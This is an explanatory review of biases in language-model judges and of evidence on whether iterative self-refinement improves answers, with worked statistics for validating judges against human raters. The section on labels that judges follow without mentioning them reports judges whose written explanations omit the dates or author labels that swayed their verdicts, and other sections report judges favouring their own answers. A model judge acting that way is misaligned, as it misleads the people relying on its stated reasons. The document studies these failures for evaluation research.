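Refinement-aware bias is one of the twelve biases in Ye and colleagues' CALM test suite from October 2024. They took 500 questions, mainly open-ended ones on general knowledge and the humanities, whose answers had clear room for improvement. Six judges scored each refined answer alone and then scored it again with its refinement history, which included the original answer. If y is the average score without the history and y′ the average score with it, then

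$$\text{error rate} = \left|1 - \frac{y}{y'}\right|$$

| Judge | Refined answer alone | With its history | Change | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.23 | 4.94 | −0.29 | 5.80% |
| GPT-4o | 7.44 | 7.20 | −0.24 | 3.33% |
| GLM-4 | 7.64 | 7.73 | +0.09 | 1.15% |
| Qwen2 | 7.29 | 7.39 | +0.10 | 1.33% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 8.31 | 8.45 | +0.14 | 1.66% |
| Claude 3.5 | 7.51 | 7.68 | +0.17 | 2.17% |

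The error rate doesn't show whether scores rose or fell. Showing the history raised the average score for four judges and lowered it for two, and the average change across all six was almost exactly zero. This doesn't fit Ye and colleagues' remark that the judge "consistently scored refined answers higher". They may have meant that refined answers scored higher than the original ones, but that would not be a bias if the refined answers were better.

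The test also can't isolate the effect of knowing that an answer is a revision, because seeing a weaker original may make the refined answer look good by comparison or draw attention to its remaining faults. Ye and colleagues don't report how much the average scores varied across repeated runs of the same prompt, so changes of 0.1 could be noise.

Kapetanovic and colleagues came closer to isolating the label's effect in their August 2026 study. Some of their prompts said only that the text was a revision, while others also included the attempt number and a low score from an earlier evaluation. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's scores averaged 5.00 out of 5 with no note, 4.80 when the prompt said that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when it also included an earlier score.

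In a second test, GPT-4.1 reviewed 222 marketing messages that another model had misclassified. It corrected 21.6% of the errors with no note and 23.0% when told that it was looking at a revision, but only 11.3% when it also saw the earlier wrong label. In these two cases, seeing the earlier verdict had a larger effect than seeing the word "revision".

Anchoring can also change which texts pass a filter. Across 20 texts, the full note lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score by 0.71 points on the five-point scale. The share of scores that reached the pass mark of 4 fell by 22 percentage points, although the texts had not changed. A loop that gives its judge old scores could therefore reject good revisions because the earlier versions were poor.

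### Labels that judges follow without mentioning

A judge's explanation may not reveal that a label affected its verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) added invented labels to 100 pairs of explanations of factual topics and 100 pairs of stories, then swapped the labels. They tested six judges from 2024 and 2025.

GPT-4o chose the first explanation 30 percentage points more often when it was dated 2025 and the second 1950 than when the dates were reversed. Dates also shifted GPT-4o's choices between stories by 16 points and Claude 3 Haiku's by 71, although a date seems less relevant to a story than to a factual answer, which can become outdated.

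Four of the six judges never mentioned the dates when explaining their verdicts on factual answers. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B mentioned them in about half of their explanations, but the dates still shifted their choices by more than 30 points. For stories, every judge mentioned the dates in at most 5% of its explanations.

The judges also tended to prefer answers labelled as human to those labelled as a language model's, but mentioned the label in at most 2% of their explanations. The effect on GPT-4o was 6 points for factual answers and 16 for stories. The label "expert" had a larger effect on GPT-4o's choices between factual answers, while labels giving the author's gender had no consistent effect on any judge. An earlier paper (Marioriyad et al., 2025) found the same order of preference: expert, human, language model, unknown.

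None of these studies tested labels such as "final version" or "latest draft", but the results for dates suggest that such labels could lead judges to favour later revisions. Swapping the labels is a better way to check for this bias than reading the judge's reasons.

Judges also respond to reports of other people's opinions. When the prompt in CALM included an invented claim that most people preferred one of the answers, Claude 3.5 kept 61.0% of its verdicts, compared with 91.5% when the prompt was repeated without the claim. This is a bias because the majority was invented, although giving some weight to a real one would be reasonable.

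### Hiding labels and warning the judge

The simplest remedy is blind judging, which removes names, dates, version numbers and earlier scores from the prompt. This adds no expense and eliminates the effects of those labels. The answer may also need editing, because an opening such as "In this improved version" labels it as a revision.

A judge can still recognize its own phrasing when answers are unlabelled, as GPT-4 often could with its own summaries. Having a third model rewrite all the answers in one style, as Chae and colleagues did with the research proposals, should reduce this problem. But if two drafts differ mainly in style, rewriting them would erase the difference the judge is supposed to assess.

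Telling the judge to ignore the information is less reliable than removing it. On a summary that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested, the note about earlier attempts lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.43 points without a warning to ignore it and by 0.46 with one. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63. But on marketing messages that had originally been classified correctly, a false earlier label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 7.8 points without the warning and had no measurable effect with it.

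Asking a judge to check itself for bias can make it more biased. In *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges preferred their own wrong answer to another model's correct one. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B did this 7% of the time. When the researchers asked it to reconsider its verdicts and correct any bias, the figure rose to 41%.

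Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but Liu and colleagues found mixed results. On the same questions, a reasoning version of Llama chose its own wrong answer only 1% of the time, while the rate for Qwen2.5 7B barely changed, from 63% to 62%. Training the models on answers that a group of models tended to agree on lowered Qwen's rate only to 52%.

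### Other judges and panels

A model cannot favour its own writing if a different model is the judge, but a related judge may share its preferences. In Koyama and colleagues' study, models built on Qwen tended to favour one another, and LLaVA-1.5 favoured two successors that had reused parts of its training. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving a whole family of models for judging, but warns that overlapping training data may preserve some of the bias. Wataoka and colleagues' results also suggest that changing the judge may not remove the bias, because a judge can find another model's writing familiar.

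A panel dilutes any one judge's preferences. Koyama and colleagues combined five of their models into a panel, with weights based on human ratings of captions. When InternVL2.5-8B judged without reference captions, its preference score for its own captions was 3.03, while the panel's score for the same captions was 0.34. The panel agreed with human ratings about as well as GPT-4o on one dataset and slightly less well on another.

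The members have to differ for this to work. Autoreason's three judges were fresh calls to the same model, so voting could average out their random errors but not a preference they all shared.

### Correcting the ratings afterwards

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, try to correct the ratings of individual judges instead. UDA (Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment) changes how Elo ratings respond to each verdict. Normally, an answer's writer with rating R receives

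$$R \leftarrow R + K(r - \hat{p})$$

where r is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, p̂ is the chance of winning implied by the current ratings, and K sets the size of the adjustment. In the standard system that the researchers used for comparison, K is always 32. A win between equally rated models therefore adds 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points.

UDA works as follows:

1. The judge writes its own answer to the question.
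2. The system converts this answer and the two candidates into lists of numbers that represent their content and style, and measures how similar they are.
3. A small neural network uses these measurements to choose K for this comparison and to replace the win or loss with a value between 0 and 1.
4. The system updates both ratings with the new values.

For a verdict that seems unreliable, the network might set K to 8 and count the win as 0.7. The winner would then gain 8 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 1.6 points instead of 16. The network is trained without human labels to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all the judges.

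Zhang and colleagues trained the network on verdicts from ten judges and tested it on 100 new questions with human ratings:

| Method | Spread between judges (Elo points) | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Elo, one judge at a time | 194 | 0.65 |
| UDA | 71 | 0.81 |
| UDA without the judge's own answer | 66 | 0.51 |
| Average of all ten judges, standard Elo | – | 0.89 |

When the judge's own answer was left out, the judges agreed with each other slightly more but with people much less. Agreement among judges is therefore a poor sign of accuracy on its own. The judge's own answer seems to help the network distinguish self-preference from a real difference in quality.

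A plain average of the ten judges matched human ratings better than UDA did. Once its network is trained, though, UDA needs less computation, because it can correct one judge without running the other nine. The correlations are uncertain because they are based on the ratings of only ten models.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that UDA can reinforce a bias that most of the judges share, such as a preference for long answers. UDA may also have little to correct in a refinement loop where the judge wrote every version, because all the drafts are likely to resemble the judge's own answer about equally.

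## Do extra rounds of refinement improve answers?

Order, length, layout and labels can all sway a language model judge, so its preference for later versions is weak evidence that they are better. Stronger evidence comes from answer keys, programs that check the output, fixed lists of requirements, and people who don't know which version is which. By these measures, models that revise without outside feedback usually improve their answers only a little and sometimes make them worse, but outside information about their mistakes can help them improve a great deal.

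### The dispute of 2023

Madaan and colleagues tested *Self-Refine* on seven tasks. The table shows their results for GPT-4, in per cent.

| Task | First answer | Refined answer | What measured quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a dialogue | 25.4 | 74.6 | GPT-4's preference |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 3.8 | 36.2 | GPT-4's preference |
| Writing a text with given words | 15.0 | 45.0 | A program |
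| Making code more readable | 27.4 | 56.2 | GPT-4, checking variable names |
| Inventing an acronym | 30.4 | 56.0 | GPT-4's preference |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 | A program |
| School mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 | An answer key |

GPT-4 was both writer and judge on four of the tasks, including the two with the largest gains. The other three tasks had an independent measure, with gains of 30, 8.7 and 0.2 points. The dialogue figures also make the improvement look larger than it was, because they are shares of the same comparisons and add up to 100. The refined reply won about 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it were only as good as the original.

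Madaan and colleagues also compared some of the answers themselves, without knowing which were refined. They chose the refined text over the first version by 75% to 21% on sentiment reversal, 48% to 20% on dialogue, and 45% to 12% on acronyms. They had no preference in the remaining cases. This is evidence that people liked the revisions, although the inventors of a method may recognise its typical output even when the labels are hidden.

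The first round of refinement produced most of the improvement. Averaged over three models, the score for writing with given words rose from 29.0 to 40.3, then 46.7, then 49.7 over three rounds. The score for making code faster rose from 22.0 to 27.0, then 27.9, then 28.8. Mathematics scores hardly improved, because ChatGPT found nothing wrong with 94% of the answers it was asked to criticize. The gain in mathematics rose to about 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

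Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that outside help of this kind explained several published gains on reasoning tasks. Two earlier methods had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of revision, with and without the key. They also used an answer key to score the results, shown here as percentages correct.

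| Model and test | First answer | Revised, key stops the loop | Revised twice, no key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, commonsense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

When the loop uses the answer key to revise only wrong answers, accuracy cannot fall, and each revision gives the model another chance to be right. The commonsense questions have five options each, so a model that ruled out its rejected options and guessed among the rest would fix, on average, a quarter of its errors in one round and half in two. Two rounds of guessing would therefore raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9% without any criticism, only slightly below its actual result of 89.7%.

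Without the answer key, all four scores fell. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the request for criticism on two other models, and none of them helped. After two rounds, Llama 2's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5%, depending on the wording, while GPT-4-Turbo's fell from 91.5% to 90% or 91%. In mathematics, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

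A little algebra shows why revision is risky for a model that is usually right. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. The new accuracy is

$$a' = a + (1-a)f - ab$$

so revision helps only if

$$\frac{f}{b} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

If a model starts at 50% accuracy, refinement raises accuracy when it fixes a larger share of the wrong answers than it breaks of the right ones. At GPT-4's 95.5%, the share fixed has to be more than 21 times the share broken, because there are about 21 right answers for every wrong one.

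Huang and colleagues also compared multi-agent debate, in which three copies of a model criticise one another's solutions, with taking the most common answer from the same number of independent responses. On school mathematics, debate scored 83.2% with six responses and 83.0% with nine, while taking the most common answer scored 85.3% with six and 88.2% with nine. Debate did beat a single answer (76.7%), but mostly because it drew on several attempts.

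Huang and colleagues' last complaint was that the first prompt in *Self-Refine*'s task of writing with given words did not clearly require all of the words, while the feedback pointed out the missing ones. With that prompt, refinement raised ChatGPT's score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues added the requirement to the first prompt, a newer version of the model scored 81.8% before any refinement, and refining those answers lowered the score to 75.1%.

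These models are long obsolete, and Huang and colleagues limited their claim to reasoning. They acknowledged that a model may be able to tell whether a text is offensive or in the wrong style even if it can't find an error in its own proof.

### Knowing what to fix

In November 2025, *RefineBench* tested refinement on newer models and on tasks beyond mathematics. Its 1,000 problems cover 11 fields and include essay questions from Korean universities and the California bar exam. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions. Some checklists came from the institutions that set the exams. For most of the others, three language models drafted the items from a reference answer, and the researchers edited them. Experts with doctorates reviewed 854 checklist items and judged 96.1% appropriate.

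GPT-4.1 marks the answers against the checklist. It is still a model judge, but it checks one version against fixed questions rather than choosing between two versions. An answer passes only if it meets every item. This standard is strict because an answer with a 90% chance of meeting each of ten independent items would pass only 35% of the time.

The researchers gave 34 models up to five turns, a first answer and four revisions. In the unaided condition, the model received no feedback and could stop whenever it considered the answer finished. In the guided condition, they told it which items its last answer had failed. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed.

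| Model | First answer | Unaided, turn 5 | Guided, turn 3 | Guided, turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 87.9 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 73.9 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 94.3 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 77.7 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 21.2 | 30.1 |

Unaided revision changed the models' pass rates by between −2.5 and +2.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest unaided pass rate, at 31.3%. Most models stopped after three or four turns, when most of their answers were still failing. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 2.1 points in the first revision and nothing afterwards.

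The guided scores call for some caution because the feedback consists of the marking criteria themselves. On a question with a single right answer, a failed item may come close to giving away the solution. In a further test, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the whole checklist without being told which items it had failed, and its pass rate reached 75.8% by the fifth turn. Knowing the criteria alone therefore accounted for 44.5 of the 63.4 points between its unaided and guided results.

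Huang and colleagues' point about first prompts applies here too, because the models saw the checklist only after writing a first answer. If the original question had included the checklist, the first answer might have scored nearly as well as the revised one, leaving less room for revision to improve it.

Most large models could make a correction once they knew it was needed, but they were poor at noticing the need. When they saw only half of the checklist, they handled those items well but still struggled with the rest.

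DeepSeek-R1's first revision was unproductive, changing 1.4% of the checked results from wrong to right and 2.6% from right to wrong, while leaving 96% as they were. Its reasoning also became 69.7% shorter after the first turn. In the researchers' example, the model first explored several approaches to a probability problem, but by the third turn it was mainly confirming that its existing solution looked consistent.

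The effect of revision also depended on the subject. Unaided revision raised Claude Opus 4.1's score on law by 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 5.0, but neither improved much in mathematics. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. The law scores may have risen because a second pass over a bar-exam essay can add a legal issue that the first pass missed, which earns points on a checklist. If so, the claim that models can't improve open-ended answers by themselves is too strong.

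GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are more than a year old, so the figures for unaided refinement may understate what current models can do. The benefit of outside information seems more likely to hold for newer models. The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* linked successful correction to reliable external feedback or large-scale fine-tuning, and the one clear coding gain in Autoreason came from a loop that had access to test results.

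### First rounds and later rounds

In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured what each additional round contributes. They gave each of three small reasoning models a worked solution to a similar problem, and the model drew advice from it for its own attempt. The model then revised its reasoning for up to three rounds. In each round it proposed changes, reviewed the proposals and applied the best one.

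Answers to the competition mathematics problems of AIME 2025 and the science questions of GPQA Diamond were scored against answer keys. For two sets of open-ended questions, one on engineering and one on general topics, GPT-4.1 wrote a reference answer to each question and then decided whether the model's answer matched it. The table shows the average of the three models' scores.

| Test | No revision | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
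|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 47.8 | 50.7 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 51.1 | 52.3 | 52.5 | 53.2 |
| Engineering | 44.7 | 45.3 | 45.7 | 45.0 |
| General | 58.5 | 57.6 | 57.9 | 57.7 |

Most of the gain in mathematics came in the first round. GPQA scores kept rising slowly, engineering scores rose and then fell back, and scores on the general questions dropped slightly in round 1 and did not recover. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, improved on all four tests, while the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 51.7% to 48.2% on the general questions.

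These differences are small. AIME has 30 problems, so five runs give 150 attempts per model, and the 7-billion model's gain of 3.3 points amounts to five more correct attempts. The losses on open-ended questions are doubtful too. Wang and colleagues point out that scoring against a single reference answer can penalise a revision that is correct but takes a different approach.

The paper's headline scores also have a milder version of the answer-key problem. They match the best refined round for each model and test, which was round 1 in some cases and round 3 in others. A user without the marks wouldn't know which round to keep.

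Even with that advantage, refinement did not clearly beat voting. Wang and colleagues compared it with taking the most common of 32 independent answers, using roughly as many calls. Voting scored 0.7 to 2 points higher for all three models on AIME, but refinement scored higher for two of the three on GPQA. JETTS had also found no meaningful advantage for refinement over choosing from ten separate attempts.

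One result favours unaided revision. Wang and colleagues' baseline, ordinary *Self-Refine* without the worked solutions, beat the direct answer in five of six cases, by 1.2 to 6.7 points. The older models in Huang and colleagues' tests mostly got worse. Training in step-by-step reasoning may have made newer models better at checking their work, although voting offers a similar benefit.

Later rounds can also improve one measure at the expense of another. In *GIER* (2025), a model looks for gaps in its answer and revises it. When the model verified scientific claims, the share of relevant evidence it found rose by 8.3%, 5.4% and 1.7% in the first three rounds, then levelled off and slipped. The accuracy of its verdicts didn't change. On questions about privacy policies, it found more of the relevant sentences in every round, but a growing share of what it selected was irrelevant.

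Results from 2026 mostly repeat the pattern of early gains. *From Stages to States* (2026) tests a method in which a model re-evaluates and updates its own reasoning about questions with pictures, without a separate critic. The first round added between 0.04 and 3.62 points, depending on the model and the test, and the best round scored at most 4.91 points above the start. In *Write, Execute, Refine* (2026), a model rewrites an agent's instructions after seeing what happened when the agent used them. The success rate was 67.3% at first, then 70.7%, 76.6% and 75.3% after successive revisions. The final drop is about two of 150 tasks.

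The useful number of rounds varies a lot between models, even on one task. *TableSeek* (2026) measures how often a model finds the right table in a large collection. Qwen3-30B nearly doubled its hit rate over seven rounds, from 20.1% to 39.2%. Qwen3.5-9B started at 30.6% and stopped improving after five rounds, at 36.8%. GLM-Z1 initially jumped to 20.6%, then gained only about 2 more points by round 8.

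Later rounds of refinement can help even when the first does little, so a poor first round is not always a reason to stop. In *GameAnything* (2026), coding models build playable games and revise them using feedback from a critic and a memory of earlier attempts. After one round, construction scores had risen by 0.8 points for Qwen3.8-Flash and 1.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and neither gain was distinguishable from chance. After three rounds, the gains were 14.8 and 7.6 points.

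*GameAnything* also compares the cost of refinement with that of a better writer:

| Model | Rounds | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 | 51.4 | $0.26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 | 59.1 | $1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 59.2 | $1.84 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3 | 50.0 | $1.90 |

Three rounds of refinement raised DeepSeek's score to match Sonnet 5.5's, at a slightly lower cost. They weren't worth the money for Qwen, because an unrevised DeepSeek game scored higher than a refined Qwen game and cost about a seventh as much.

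### A blind test with finance professionals

Business reports have no test suite or answer key, so outside information about their faults has to come from readers. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) tested revision based on such feedback at Microsoft and had people judge the result. It is the most direct human test of revision among recent studies, though the revision was guided by experts.

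1. Three chatbots answered 520 questions about companies, such as how a firm differs from its competitors.
2. A total of 411 finance professionals compared the three answers to each question, voted for the best, and wrote what they liked and what they would change.
3. A language model revised the answers in two ways. One used the written critiques. The other used only the votes, and had the model work out for itself what made the winning answer better than its rivals.
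4. For 50 questions on which the voters had largely agreed, 100 other professionals rated the winning answer and its two revisions from 1 to 10. They did not know which was which, and the positions were random.

| Version | Mean rating | Questions on which it had the highest mean |
|---|---|---|
| Original (the experts' favourite) | 6.87 | 18 of 50 |
| Revised from critiques | 7.33 | 22 of 50 |
| Revised from votes | 7.29 | 10 of 50 |

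Both revisions scored higher than the original by a statistically significant margin, but they did not differ significantly from each other. The originals were already fairly strong, since each had won against two alternatives. The gain was still modest, at less than half a point, while individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2. The significance tests also seem to treat the 500 ratings of each version as independent, though each rater supplied five of them, so the evidence is probably a little weaker than the p-values indicate.

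It is unclear how much the experts' comments contributed. Revisions based on votes, with no written criticism, did almost as well, but the model was still told which answer people preferred and could borrow material from the other two. Ling and colleagues did not test a plain request to improve the answer, which might have produced some or all of the half-point gain on its own.

The two methods improved answers in different ways. Revisions based on critiques tended to be better organised and to add detail specific to the company. Revisions based on votes were better at cutting irrelevant material, and one cut a digressive answer from 1,643 words to 478.

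Layout may account for part of the preference. Both methods changed the tables in most answers and usually the summaries too, and Ling and colleagues warn that showing answers side by side draws attention to structure and away from close reading. The ratings were also not a fact check. A revision can introduce an invented figure that a reader with a few minutes per question won't notice. In a financial report, that could matter more than a missing summary.

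The test also covers only one round of revision. The human evidence on later rounds of open-ended writing is older and less encouraging. Pan and colleagues' raters saw little improvement in the depth, detail or style of essays after the first rewrite, in a loop with no outside feedback.

### Weak and strong starting answers

In Ling and colleagues' data, revision raised the ratings of the weakest original answers by up to 4 points and lowered the ratings of the strongest, those rated 9 or 10, by 2.2 points on average. The correlation between an original answer's rating and its gain was −0.90. Ling and colleagues attribute the drop to unnecessary restructuring, which diluted the specific content of answers that were already good.

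That correlation is too strong to take at face value. The gain is the revised rating minus the original rating, so a lucky high rating for an original makes it look strong and also makes its gain look small. If the ratings of originals and revisions were unrelated and equally spread out, the correlation would still be −0.71. With only about ten ratings per question, luck could easily have shifted the results. Using one group's ratings to sort the originals into weak and strong, and a second group's to measure the gain, would remove this effect.

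Some of the pattern is probably real. Revising an answer with few faults can fix little and damage a lot, as the algebra for right and wrong answers implies. Kim's loop for converting pictures of tables damaged good tables in this way. But a weak first answer doesn't guarantee improvement. The weakest models in *RefineBench* had the most room to improve but gained almost nothing from revising unaided, because they couldn't find their own faults. Even with guidance, Llama 3.1 8B reached only 30.1%.

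Ling and colleagues recommend revising only those answers whose estimated quality falls below a practical threshold, which requires rating each original answer first. The professionals who supplied their ratings took a median of 21 minutes for five questions, so a model would have to do the rating for any large set of answers. The threshold would then be reliable only to the extent that the model's ratings agreed with readers' judgments.

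## How a judge's ranking is checked against human preferences

Researchers check a judge's verdicts against human preferences by having people evaluate a sample of the same answers. They can measure agreement in several ways, and a judge can do well on one measure while being wrong about whether revision helped.

Suppose that people and a judge each compare a revision with the original on 200 questions, with one human vote per question and no ties:

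| | People prefer the revision | People prefer the original | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers the revision | 98 | 42 | 140 |
| Judge prefers the original | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 116 | 84 | 200 |

### Agreement, with and without chance

The judge and the people agree on 140 of the 200 pairs (98 + 42), so the agreement rate is 70%, but this figure doesn't show which way the errors go. The judge prefers the revision in 42 of the 60 disagreements, so the revision's win rate is 70% by the judge's choices and 58% by people's. If the disagreements had split 30–30, the agreement rate would still be 70%, but the judge's win rate would match people's.

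Agreement can also be high by luck when one version usually wins. If people prefer the revision on 90% of questions, a judge that ignores the answers and picks the revision at random 90% of the time will agree with them on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o as the observed agreement and p_e as the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

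Kappa is 0 for the random judge and 1 for perfect agreement. In the table, chance agreement is 0.70 × 0.58 + 0.30 × 0.42 = 0.532, so kappa is 0.36.

Kappa, too, is barely affected by the direction of the errors. The 30–30 split would remove the 12-point bias but raise kappa only from 0.36 to 0.38. Kappa also depends on how often one version is preferred over the other. An agreement rate of 90% gives a kappa of 0.80 when people and the judge each prefer the revision on half the questions, but only 0.44 when each prefers it on 90% of them. A falling kappa over several rounds may therefore mean only that the revisions are winning more often.

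### Very different systems and neighbouring versions

Rank correlation compares the judge's final ranking of systems with the human one. It suits leaderboards, where errors in single verdicts largely cancel out. But it gives equal weight to pairs of systems that are easy to rank and pairs that are hard, and most pairs are easy when the systems are very different.

Suppose three models each write an original answer and a revision, and that every revision is slightly worse. The judge scores the originals correctly but overrates the revisions by 0.4 points:

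| Answer | Human score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model, original | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Strong model, revision | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| Middling model, original | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Middling model, revision | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Weak model, original | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Weak model, revision | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The judge ranks the three models perfectly but gets every revision wrong. It orders 12 of the 15 pairs among the six answers correctly, for a Kendall's tau of 0.6. With ten equally well-separated models, it would still get all ten revisions wrong, but it would order 180 of 190 pairs correctly and tau would be 0.89, about the same as the 0.90 that Zhong and colleagues found between their judge and their experts.

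A high correlation over systems is therefore weak evidence about drafts. The useful figure is the agreement on pairs of neighbouring versions, reported separately.

### When people disagree with each other

All these measures treat the human verdict as correct, but people often disagree. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, measured human agreement on 20 datasets with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works with any number of raters and with missing votes. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the sentiment of restaurant reviews, 0.28 for preferences between text answers in the MultiPref dataset, and 0.12 or lower for preferences between generated images, videos or speech clips.

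Low agreement can mean careless raters or vague instructions, but it can also mean that tastes differ. A human win rate of 58% could mean that everyone agrees 58% of the revisions are better, or that raters split 58–42 on every pair. Two raters of the same pair would always agree in the first case, but only 51% of the time in the second. A judge used to filter revisions could reject the worse 42% in the first case, but in the second a small majority prefers every revision, so there is nothing to reject. One vote per pair can't distinguish the two cases, so at least some pairs need several raters.

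### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that no accepted value of agreement or correlation settles whether a judge may replace a person. They propose a test that compares the judge with each human rater in turn. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, measure how well the judge's label matches those of the remaining raters, and how well the omitted rater's label matches them.
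2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the omitted rater, and the share on which the rater did at least as well as the judge. Items on which they did equally well count towards both shares.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly greater than the rater's share minus an allowance ε. The allowance reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
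4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

If three raters vote A, A and B and the judge votes A, leaving out the third rater gives the judge a win, because the judge's vote matches both remaining votes and the third rater's matches neither. Leaving out the first rater gives a draw, because the judge and that rater both voted A.

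Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. On MT-Bench, where three experts agreed with each other 66% of the time, no model with a plain prompt beat even one expert. But a judge can fail simply because the sample is small. The MT-Bench data had 120 items with about two experts each, so leaving one expert out often left only one to compare with. The result therefore may not contradict the 2023 study, in which GPT-4 agreed with raters about as often as they agreed with each other.

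The original test also requires the same people to label every item, which is awkward for refined answers because reading one version of an essay can influence how a rater judges the next. Omar and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the 2025 paper, removed this requirement. Their procedure repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the judge's label, and calculates alpha for both panels. The judge passes if the replacement raises disagreement by less than a tenth, tested at the 5% significance level. For example, if the human alpha is 0.28, disagreement is 0.72, so alpha must fall by less than 0.072.

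Of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, 71 (35%) passed when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. With each judge's best prompt for each dataset, 47% passed, though some of those passes are likely to be luck because the best of several attempts was picked. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed with at least one prompt on 16 of 20 datasets, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. Every judge passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about persuasion.

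One dataset had known correct labels, which made it possible to check the test itself. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

Passing the test means little when people hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once alpha, the measure of human agreement, fell below 0.1, because the test's allowance grows as that agreement falls. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where alpha is at least 0.2, and most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fall below that.

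A judge that deserves to pass can still give a wrong win rate. Suppose two people agree on 70% of the pairs in the opening example, as often as the judge agrees with a person. The judge could then pass as an ordinary rater, but its win rate would still be 12 points too high. When many people vote, their errors partly cancel, whereas a single judge repeats the same bias on every pair.

### Correcting many verdicts with a few human labels

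If the size of the lean is known, it can be subtracted. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, does this with a small random sample that both people and the judge have labelled. Let the judge give verdicts on N pairs, and let people and the judge both label n further pairs. With j for the judge's verdict and h for the human one (1 if the revision wins, 0 if not), the corrected win rate is

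$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} j_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - j_i)$$

The first term is the judge's win rate on the large sample, and the second is its average error on the small one.

Say the judge prefers the revision in 70% of 2,000 pairs, and the 200 pairs in the opening table are the human sample. There the judge again says 70% and people say 58%, so the corrected estimate is 70 + (58 − 70) = 58%. Its standard error is

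$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(j)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(h-j)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.21}{2000} + \frac{0.2856}{200}} = 0.039$$

or 3.9 percentage points. The 200 human labels alone also give 58%, with a standard error of only 3.5 points. The simple correction has made the estimate worse, because the judge disagrees with people so often that measuring its error takes more labels than measuring the win rate directly.

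A refinement of the method fixes this by mixing the two estimates, with weight λ on the corrected one and 1 − λ on the human labels alone. The best weight is

$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h, j)}{(1 + n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(j)}$$

which is 0.36 here and brings the standard error down to 3.3 points.

| Method | Estimated win rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 2,000 pairs | 70% | 1.0 |
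| People alone, 200 pairs | 58% | 3.5 |
| Simple correction | 58% | 3.9 |
| Correction with the best weight | 58% | 3.3 |

The estimate based only on the judge's choices has by far the smallest standard error, but it is the only one that gives the wrong answer. The last three estimates are equal because the judge happened to choose the revision at the same rate in both samples. If it had chosen the revision in 73% of the 2,000 pairs, the simple correction would give 61% and the weighted correction 59%.

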